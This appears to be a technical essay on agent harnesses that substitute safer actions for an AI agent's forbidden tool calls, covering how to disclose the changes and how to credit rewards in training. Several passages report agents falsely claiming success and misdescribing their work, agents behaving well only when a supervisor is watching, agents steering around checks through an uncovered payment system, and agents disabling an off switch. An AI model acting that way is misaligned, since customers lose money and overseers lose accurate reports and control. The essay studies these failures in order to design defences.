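The calculation assumes one main comparison, which should be between silent and disclosed substitution. If the shop compares all six pairs of replies, a standard correction for testing several at once raises the number to about 310 runs per reply.

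It also assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating customer 4417's refund 200 times would measure the agent's behaviour on that refund very precisely but give little information about other refunds. Writing 40 different cases and running each five times would be better, with the same cases used for every reply. Runs of the same case will still often resemble each other, so the analysis should group them by case, as Kraishan did with tasks, and the shop may need more than 200 runs per reply to detect the same difference.

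## What to tell the user

Suppose the harness gives the agent an accurate result: the shop has paid $500, $700 awaits review, and the account is hidden but recoverable. Customer 4417 sees only the agent's email, which reads, "All done. We've deleted your data and refunded your $1,200."

When $500 arrives, the customer may assume the rest is on its way and wait until it is too late to dispute the charge with their bank. If they call the shop, an employee will search for the account and find nothing. If somebody steals the shop's data that month, the customer may get a warning about records they thought had been deleted. And if they regret closing the account, they won't ask the shop to restore it, because they think it is gone.

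### How the change drops out of the summary

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding faults in agents' runs, has a category called "state false report" for cases where a tool returns a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome, and the agent reports success. In one example, three files upload and two fail, but the agent tells the user that all five uploaded. The benchmark labels the false report separately from any earlier mistake in the action, which is also a sensible way to score tests of substitution.

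*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measured false claims of success in simulated customer service, using τ²-bench runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. One airline agent told a customer that it had refunded $686, but the database contained no refund. Agents claimed success in their last message in 45% of failed airline jobs and 47% of failed retail jobs. The rate ranged from 13% to 79% of all failures, depending on the model.

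In telecom jobs it was only 3%. The simulated customer in those jobs could check the state of the system independently, which may have kept the agents honest. The telecom jobs differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it is still a good reason to let customers check a refund's status themselves. An account deletion is harder for customers to verify, because they can't log in whether the shop has erased the account or only hidden it.

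*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied failures reported by users. In 679 of the reports (10.3%), an agent misdescribed its own actions. One user found out later that the agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, though it said it had. These figures don't show how often agents make false claims, since users can only report the ones they discover.

None of these studies tested substitution, but they show that an agent's summary is an unreliable way to tell a customer about missing money, even if the agent received a perfect result message.

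### Who needs to know

At least three people have an interest in the account closure: the employee who gave the agent the job, the administrator who wrote the refund rule, and the customer.

| Person | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | What the agent requested, what the harness ran, what remains undone and who will deal with it | Before the call runs if their answer could change it, otherwise with the result |
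| Administrator | Which rule applied, both versions of the call, and how often this happens | In a regular summary, or immediately if a rewrite fails |
| Customer | How much money they have received, whether their data still exists, and what happens next | In the first message about the refund or deletion, and again when the outstanding part is settled |

A customer who talks to the agent directly both gives the instruction and is affected by the result. They still shouldn't see the notice written for an employee, because it might mention a fraud check or another customer's order.

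The administrator doesn't need an alert for every $500 refund, but the totals are useful. If reviewers approve the outstanding amount in 95 of 100 cases, the limit is probably too low. The administrator could then raise it, which would help customers more than a better notice would.

The first notice to the customer is out of date once a reviewer approves the $700 or the shop erases the account. The follow-up message is easy to forget, so the harness should send it when the review closes or the purge succeeds, without waiting for an agent to resume the conversation.

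### When to tell them

The shop can describe possible substitutions in a general notice before any job begins, show the user the changed call before it runs, or report the change with the result. The choice depends on whether the user's answer could change what the harness does, and whether anyone can fix a mistake afterwards.

| Substitution | Suitable disclosure |
|---|---|
| Blank lines removed from a test report | General notice |
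| Page size lowered | General notice, plus a note with any incomplete list |
| Dry run in place of a clean-up script | With the result, starting with "Nothing has been deleted" |
| Refund lowered to $500 when the order records confirm the debt | With the result, to the employee and the customer |
| Any other payment lowered | Before the call runs |
| Soft delete in place of permanent deletion | Before the call runs, and again with the result |
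| Message masked or shortened | Before sending |

Users always need a notice about the specific substitution when it involves money, deletions or messages. A customer who reads "agents may pay refunds in parts" in a shop's terms still wouldn't know whether an agent had split their own refund.

Substitutes such as a smaller payment, a soft delete or a shortened message usually need approval first as well, because they may not serve the original purpose. The confirmed refund is an exception, since asking would only delay money the shop owes.

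A general notice is enough for small, reversible changes that don't affect anyone's decisions. Research on aircraft automation suggests that the notice can also prepare people for changes that happen too quickly to explain at the time.

### Surprises in the cockpit

Human-factors researchers call it "automation surprise" when a crew expects the automation to do one thing and it does another. One cause is software that changes its behaviour depending on how it interprets a pilot's input, which is close to what a harness does when it substitutes a safer action for an agent's forbidden tool call.

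In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the captain pulled back on the sidestick for the landing, but the aircraft's alpha protection inhibited the flare, the nose-up movement just before touchdown. Alpha protection prevents a stall by limiting the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a forum thread that quotes the accident report, describes a simulation which indicated that the system had weakened the captain's inputs in the last 50 feet, even though the aircraft was still about 3.5 degrees below its maximum angle. Airbus's training material didn't describe this effect. The same protection had let the captain pull the stick all the way back without risking a stall.

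The NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the United States, concluded that training on the effect would help pilots understand it better, and recommended requiring airlines that fly Airbus aircraft to cover the effect in ground training. Such training gives people who will use the system many times general notice of a change that may well be beneficial.

The lesson applies to the shop's employees, who should learn before their first job that the harness may lower a refund or replace a deletion. It applies less well to a customer who contacts the shop once. The pilot had seconds to act and could feel the aircraft respond, while an employee has time to read a notice but without one may not discover a change for weeks. We also can't tell from one accident how much advance training helps.

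### Showing the changed call before it runs

In Claude Code, a hook can return new arguments for a tool call together with the decision "ask". According to Anthropic's documentation, the user then sees a permission prompt with the modified input, the hook's reason, and a label showing where the hook came from, such as the user's settings or a plugin.

For a disputed refund, the modified input would show $500, so an employee who saw only that might think the agent had requested $500. The hook's reason should explain the change so that the employee can judge it as well as the payment: "The agent requested $1,200. If you approve, the shop will pay $500 and a reviewer will decide on the other $700."

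Approval by the employee doesn't inform anybody else. To tell the agent, the hook also has to return `additionalContext`. The customer sees neither message.

Somebody also has to be there to answer the prompt. In an unattended run, Claude Code denies the call and returns the hook's reason to the model in the result. The shop then pays nothing, which is safe as long as the employee finds out. An overnight job should put the changed call in a review queue and list it in the morning's report.

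### Notices and receipts from the harness

After the call runs, the harness can write the notice itself, filling a fixed template with values from the shop's ledger and database. For customer 4417, the employee's receipt might contain:

| | Refund | Account |
|---|---|---|
| **Requested** | $1,200 | Permanent deletion |
| **Executed** | $500 paid on 7 October | Account hidden on 7 October |
| **Outstanding** | $700 | Permanent deletion |
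| **Next step** | A reviewer will decide by 14 October | A reviewer will decide by 14 October |

The customer's version can be two sentences: "We have refunded $500 of the $1,200 you asked for and will decide on the remaining $700 by 14 October. Your account is closed, but we still hold your data and will decide by the same date whether to erase it." The shop should state a date only if somebody is responsible for meeting it. The message must also give the customer a way to object, since they may be entitled to the full refund or immediate erasure.

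The "requested" row has to include denied calls. Suppose the harness refuses a permanent deletion, and the agent then requests a soft delete, which the harness runs as written. A receipt that compared only the soft delete as requested with the soft delete as run would show nothing outstanding, although the customer still hasn't got the permanent deletion they asked for. The receipt should list the refused deletion until a reviewer or the customer settles it.

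A receipt written by the harness is also more reliable than another model's check of the agent's summary. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, five models tried to identify false claims of success in τ²-bench runs. Their best score was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the prompt included the correct task specification. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.83 on new tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports more success with a model that compared agents' claims with their tool calls, on tasks such as sending a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached.

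That comparison would fail after a silent substitution, because the agent's history appears to support the false claim. The harness avoids this by reading the ledger.

In Claude Code, a hook that runs after the refund can return a `systemMessage`, which Claude Code shows to the user as a warning. To inform the model too, the designer has to fill in `additionalContext`. In an application built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, the warning may arrive as a separate message type, so the developer should check that the application displays it.

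Even then, the warning reaches only the person using Claude Code. The customer's notice has to go through the shop's email system, and the harness should control any statements about money and data in that email. The email tool could accept a reference to the refund and insert the amounts from the ledger, while the agent writes the greeting and answers other questions. A hook could also search the agent's draft for "$1,200" and hold the email, but it might miss wording such as "your refund has gone through in full".

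Claude Code can also run a hook when Claude finishes responding. The hook receives the last message and can send Claude back to correct it. This is a useful second check, but the employee may already have read the false statement. A notice next to the refund result reaches them earlier.

### Changing only what the user sees

Claude Code's MessageDisplay hook can replace the agent's words on the screen. If the agent writes "I refunded $1,200", the hook could show "I refunded $500". The employee would read the right amount, but the transcript and the model's history would still contain $1,200.

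If the employee next asks the agent to email the customer about the refund, the agent may reuse its original sentence, which gives the wrong amount. The hook's correction makes this error harder to notice, because the employee has already seen the correct amount and has no reason to check the one in the email.

Claude Code displays the original text instead of the replacement if the hook crashes or exceeds its time limit, which is ten seconds by default. Verbose mode always displays the original. The employee could therefore see both amounts in one session with no explanation of which is right.

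MessageDisplay suits changes that affect only appearance, such as removing formatting marks. Anthropic also suggests using it to hide API keys (passwords for software services) on the screen, although the keys remain in the transcript. To correct a false statement about a refund, the harness should give the agent the correct amount, have it write a new message, and show the employee a notice that the earlier message was wrong.

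### Telling people that their data is gone

A false statement about deletion can have legal consequences. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US case about Alexa, its voice assistant. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the complaint alleged that Amazon had falsely told users they could delete their voice recordings and location data. It also alleged that when users asked for deletion, Amazon deleted files from some databases but kept them in others.

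According to HIPAA Journal, the FTC alleged that until mid-2019, Amazon said it would delete written transcripts of children's conversations with Alexa when parents asked, but failed to do so. From January 2018 to early 2022, Amazon also allegedly kept location data in secondary storage after users had asked Amazon to delete it. Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims. In its response to the settlement, it pointed to the controls that let customers delete recordings and transcripts, and said it continuously audits and improves them.

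Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings* reports the complaint's allegation that Amazon sometimes failed to delete data when consumers asked and failed to tell them that it hadn't. According to the Justice Department, the settlement requires Amazon to tell consumers how it keeps and deletes this data.

The allegation about false statements closely resembles what happens when a shop hides an account and tells the customer that it has deleted their data. That allegation rested on the FTC Act, a general consumer protection law, though some of the claims rested on a law that protects children's data. The case didn't involve an agent or a substituted call, and a settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

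The shop is in a better position if it says that it still has the account and will erase it by a specific date. But if the law requires the shop to erase the data now, an accurate notice only documents that the shop hasn't done so.

The message should also account for copies of the user's data. "We have deleted your account" could be true of the main database but not of a backup or an analytics system. The harness should either check every system the promise covers before reporting an erasure as complete, or name the records the shop will keep and explain why.

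### When people stop reading notices

If employees see a warning whenever the harness removes a blank line, they will probably also dismiss the warning about the missing $700. Even a rare notice can go unread. *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* notes that pilots can miss alerts because their workload is high or they are concentrating too narrowly on something else. This doesn't establish how many notices are too many, but it is a good reason not to assume that users have understood a notice just because it was displayed.

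The shop should set its threshold for notifying people according to the consequences of each substitution. The harness should always notify somebody about money that wasn't paid, data that remains after a deletion request, a changed message, or a real action that it replaced with a preview. Formatting changes can go in the log. For changes in between, such as a shorter list of orders, the harness should attach a notice to the affected result without interrupting the employee.

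The threshold has to apply to the whole job as well as to each call. If the shop ignored differences under $10, a harness that cut 40 refunds by $5 each would leave $200 unpaid without notifying anybody. One receipt at the end of the job can give the total, then list all 40 cuts. Each affected customer still needs a notice but receives only one, so customers are less likely than the employee to tire of notices.

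Approval prompts need more care than receipts, because an employee who approves without reading has still authorised the payment. The shop can check whether employees read the prompts by occasionally showing them, in a test system, a changed call with an obvious mistake, such as the wrong customer number. If employees often approve these calls, the shop has too many prompts or the important details are hard to find. A larger warning may help for a while, but removing unnecessary prompts is a better solution.

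### Keeping the rule confidential

A notice can reveal a rule that the shop wants to keep secret. If the shop tells a customer that a new delivery address triggered the fraud check, a thief will use an old address next time.

As in its messages to the agent, the harness can tell the customer what happened without stating the rule: "We have paid $500. The other $700 is on hold while we review it, and we will write to you by 14 October." The employee may need to know that the fraud team has the case, and the administrator needs the exact rule. If the agent writes to customers, the harness should also leave the confidential reason out of the result it returns to the agent, because the agent might repeat it.

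The shop also has to hold payments during ordinary reviews, or the hold would reveal the investigation. It shouldn't replace the status with "refund complete", because the customer would stop asking for money that the shop may owe them.

If no true statement would protect the secret, the harness should refuse the call and pass the case to a person who knows what the shop may disclose.

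## Training agents whose actions are replaced

So far, the model behind the shop's agent has stayed the same between jobs. A mistaken belief about a refund could spread to the shop's records, but it didn't change how the agent handled other customers. But developers also train models on records of agents' runs, and a substitution in those records can change which calls the agent requests in later jobs.

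In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more reward. When a harness replaces an action, the reward comes from an action the agent didn't choose, so the training software has to credit the reward to either the requested action or the executed one.

### A decision process with replaced actions

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent chooses a in s.

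Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process with a function M(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually runs in state s when the agent follows policy π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. If nothing interferes, M(a | π, s) = π(a | s). Because M can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects or simulates the agent before letting it act.

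Suppose the shop trains its agent on simulated jobs and scores each outcome. In one job, the shop owes the customer $1,200, and the agent can make one of three calls:

- **F**, a forbidden refund of $1,200, would be worth 10.
- **S**, the substitute refund of $500, is worth 4.
- **A**, a permitted call that sends the claim to a reviewer with all the documents, is worth 6.

The harness runs S whenever the agent requests F. Leaving out the state, since there is only one, this gives

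M(F | π) = 0, M(S | π) = π(F) + π(S), M(A | π) = π(A).

### Why the label in the record matters

An agent trained only to maximise reward adapts to the rule. Requesting F earns 4 and requesting A earns 6, so the agent learns to request A. Evolution strategies train agents this way, by trying many slightly different policies and favouring those with the highest total reward. Langlois and Everitt show that the policies that meet this objective are exactly those that are optimal with the harness in place.

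Q-learning, a common alternative, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. It looks for estimates that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. The maximum covers every action a′, including those the harness would replace, and M doesn't appear in the equation at all. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world without the harness. In the shop, that policy requests F and receives 4 every time, although A would earn 6.

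This result assumes that the record names the executed action. Suppose the agent learned before the rule existed that F is worth 10, and each new reward moves the estimate for the action it is listed under halfway towards that reward. If the record lists the reward of 4 under S, the estimate for F stays at 10 and the agent keeps requesting F. If it lists the reward under F instead, the estimate for F falls to 7 and then to 5.5, which is below A's 6, so the agent switches to A after two substitutions.

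| Learner | Action credited with the 4 | What the agent learns to request | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Not needed | A | 6 |
| Q-learning | S, the executed action | F | 4 |
| Q-learning | F, the requested action | A | 6 |

Langlois and Everitt also point out that recording the requested action makes the swap part of the environment, so an agent trained with Q-learning learns to account for it. This works only if the swap depends on what the agent requests in the current state, not on other features of its policy.

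The proof that Q-learning reaches the harness-free solution requires every action to run repeatedly in every state. A strict harness never runs the forbidden action F, so an agent that started with a low estimate of F's value might never request it. A language model could easily start with a high estimate, because in most of the customer-service text it was trained on, the agent pays what the shop owes.

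The example also assumes that the grader reads the shop's ledger. If it reads only the agent's history, it awards 10 after a silent substitution, and even the reward maximiser learns to request F.

### Steering around the harness

Over several steps, an agent can also learn to avoid the harness. Langlois and Everitt examine this with a third objective, used by an algorithm called Sarsa, which estimates the value of following the current policy. To do so, it needs to know the agent's next action. "Virtual" Sarsa draws that action from the policy, even if the harness would replace it, so the agent again learns to ignore the harness. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually ran. The agent then allows for replacements in later steps but not in the current one, which gives it an incentive to steer towards states where the harness intervenes less. (This objective doesn't always have a solution.)

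The shop's agent might learn to move an order into an old billing system that the hooks don't cover and pay the refund there. A reward maximiser has the same incentive, and can also gain by wording a call so that a check misses it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

Their own main experiment tests how agents respond to a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and gets the other version 10% of the time. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before the real task, the supervisor simulates the agent. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which gives a reward of -3.

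Each algorithm was trained 100 times for 10 million steps each time, and its 100 runs all produced the same policy. The last column of the table below gives each policy's average reward, calculated from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
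| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose the real task and always completed it would average 1.8. The evolution strategy beat that by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite earning the least, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

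The shop has a similar choice. An agent that keeps requesting forbidden refunds is easy to spot in the log and does little harm as long as the harness works. If training makes those requests disappear, the agent may have learned to send claims to a reviewer or to issue refunds through the old billing system, and the shop can't tell which from the number of forbidden requests.

Two further tests show that ignoring replacements isn't always desirable. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer could get both right with Q-learning by recording the executed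 action when the supervisor intervenes and the requested action when the whisky randomizes what the agent does.

### Shields and penalties

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) studies replacement during training in more practical settings. Its shield resembles an edit automaton attached to a learner. Software builds the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and the shield replaces an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

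The agent learns from the executed action and its reward. The designer can give the unsafe action the agent requested either a penalty or the same reward as the executed action. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training, because a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent stops requesting unsafe actions, and with the shared reward it may have no reason to stop.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and a water tank. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

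Penalties hurt performance in the larger grid, where a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The only version that found the best path had no penalties and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions, and the shield ran the first safe one. The other versions settled on a worse path.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, came to a more favourable view of penalties. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using five versions of common learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. They compared four ways to record a replaced action:

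| Name | Action credited | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Requested | The reward for the executed action |
| Adaption penalty | Requested | The same reward with a penalty |
| Safe action | Executed | The reward for the executed action |
| Both | One record for each action | As in the two rows above |

They also tested different safeguards. "Replacement" ran a randomly chosen safe action, and "projection" ran the safe action closest to the one the agent requested. By these definitions, capping a refund at $500 is a projection, while a soft delete is closer to a replacement.

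On the quadrotor, averaged over all five versions, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with either safeguard. These agents also received more reward than the average agent trained without a safeguard. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because the policy is less likely to have chosen a random substitute. This was clearest with PPO, an "on-policy" algorithm, which is designed to learn from data generated by the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and crediting the executed action only with "off-policy" algorithms, which can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose.

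A penalty helps most when the agent has no other reason to stop requesting the forbidden action. Suppose A is worth only 2. Requests for F and S both earn 4, so the agent has no reason to prefer the permitted one. With a penalty of 1, a request for F earns 3, and the agent learns to request S. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses the term "action aliasing" for a problem of this kind, in which many unsafe actions lead to the same safe one and earn the same reward, however far they were from being safe. Under the shop's cap, for example, requests for $501 and $50,000 both pay $500.

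This could backfire in the shop, because the harness opens a review only when it lowers a requested amount. An agent that learned to request $500 would avoid the penalty, but nobody would review the remaining $700. Before penalising large requests, the shop should give the agent a separate way to report the full debt and reward it for doing so. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that penalties may need careful tuning in other environments, or may fail because the agent games the reward.

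Training with a shield doesn't prepare an agent to work without one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player snake game. Once the shield was removed, agents that had trained with it but had received no feedback about unsafe actions performed worse and broke the safety rules more often than agents that had never had a shield. In a separate comparison during training, a penalty of 100 for each blocked action improved learning. An agent trained inside the shop's harness may not have learned the refund rule, so its developer should test it before using it anywhere the rule isn't enforced.

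### What to record for a language model

No published experiment appears to have compared ways to record forbidden calls while training a language-model agent under a harness that replaces them. *LEANGUARD* includes a repair step that can turn a denied call into a permitted one, but it covers enforcement at runtime, not training.

The closest case is in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which used runs from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. When a language model wrote a command that ALFWorld didn't allow, the software that collected the runs replaced it with an allowed one, chosen partly by the words the two shared. In one run, the agent was already at a garbage can, and the replacement command sent it to a cabinet. The training data listed the trip to the cabinet as the action that led to the result and kept the model's own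 text only as a side note.

That was the right choice for training a world model, a system that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Crediting the result to the agent's own command would have taught the model something false about the household. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly advises training the critic, the part of some learners that estimates the value of actions, on the executed action and not only on the unsafe one the policy proposed.

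A policy needs a different record, because it has to learn the consequences of its own requests. According to *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026), developers have trained language models to use tools with PPO and with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same job. Suppose four attempts request F, F, A and A, and earn rewards of 4, 4, 6 and 6, an average of 5. If the record contains the requested calls, GRPO makes F less likely and A more likely. If it contains the executed calls, GRPO lowers the probability of S, which the model never wrote, and affects F only indirectly.

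Crediting the model with a call it didn't write may also make training unstable. *Jackpot* (2026) explains that methods like PPO assume the data came from the model being trained, and that even small mismatches, such as data from a slightly older version of the model, can destabilise training. A substituted call could be a much larger mismatch, since the model might have been very unlikely to write it.

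Langlois and Everitt's results don't settle how PPO and GRPO respond to substitution. Both are policy-gradient methods, which directly raise or lower the probability of actions. The only such method Langlois and Everitt tested was REINFORCE, an early one, on a task where the software tended to run whichever action the policy gave the lowest probability. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. They left the explanation to future work.

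Developers also train models to imitate recorded runs, a method called supervised fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model should learn to predict only the text the agent wrote, including its tool calls and final answers. If it also learns to predict tool results, it may invent them instead of calling the tool.

This rule makes silent substitutions dangerous as training data. A run might contain a request for $1,200, the result "success" and the message "We have refunded your $1,200". The training targets exclude the result but include the forbidden request and the false message, so the model learns to imitate both. The run may look like a good example because the customer was satisfied when it ended.

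The developer could replace the request with the $500 call that ran. This is less of a problem in imitation learning than in PPO because, as *SENTINEL* (2026) notes, the model is already learning from runs another policy produced. But the developer would also have to correct every later message that mentions $1,200, so it is usually simpler to leave the run out or use one in which the harness disclosed the change and the agent reported it correctly.

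The shop's log already holds both calls. It can serve all these purposes if each entry also includes the reward, any penalty and the exact result the agent read. If the log held only one call, every later developer would have to use the same label, whether or not it suited the training method.

### How far the small experiments carry over

The F, S and A example applies to environments of any size, because a reward credited to S gives a model no direct evidence about what happens when it requests F. The size of the effect for tool-calling agents is much less certain. Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor has two control inputs and a precise test of which actions are safe, while a tool call can contain any text. *SiLR* (2026), which proposes a safety gate for language-model agents, lists a fixed set of actions among the assumptions of earlier shields. Recent shielding research still uses small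 environments, such as the grids in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent has to avoid lava or an adversary.

Unlike these agents, language models can read a message that the shop paid $500 and that $700 awaits review, which gives them far more information than a lower reward does. But they may also generalise too broadly, so a penalty for $1,200 refunds might make the agent less likely to pay a permitted $400 refund.

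The shop could test this by training several copies of a small model on simulated refunds, recording substitutions differently for each copy. The simulation should include a payment tool that the harness doesn't cover, to reveal whether any copy learns to use it. For each copy, the shop should count forbidden requests, permitted refunds, reviews opened for unpaid debts and false statements to customers. It should then repeat the measurements in the simulation with the harness switched off, to check whether each copy has learned the refund rule and still sends large claims to a reviewer. A copy that has learned to rely on the harness will pay those claims in full.
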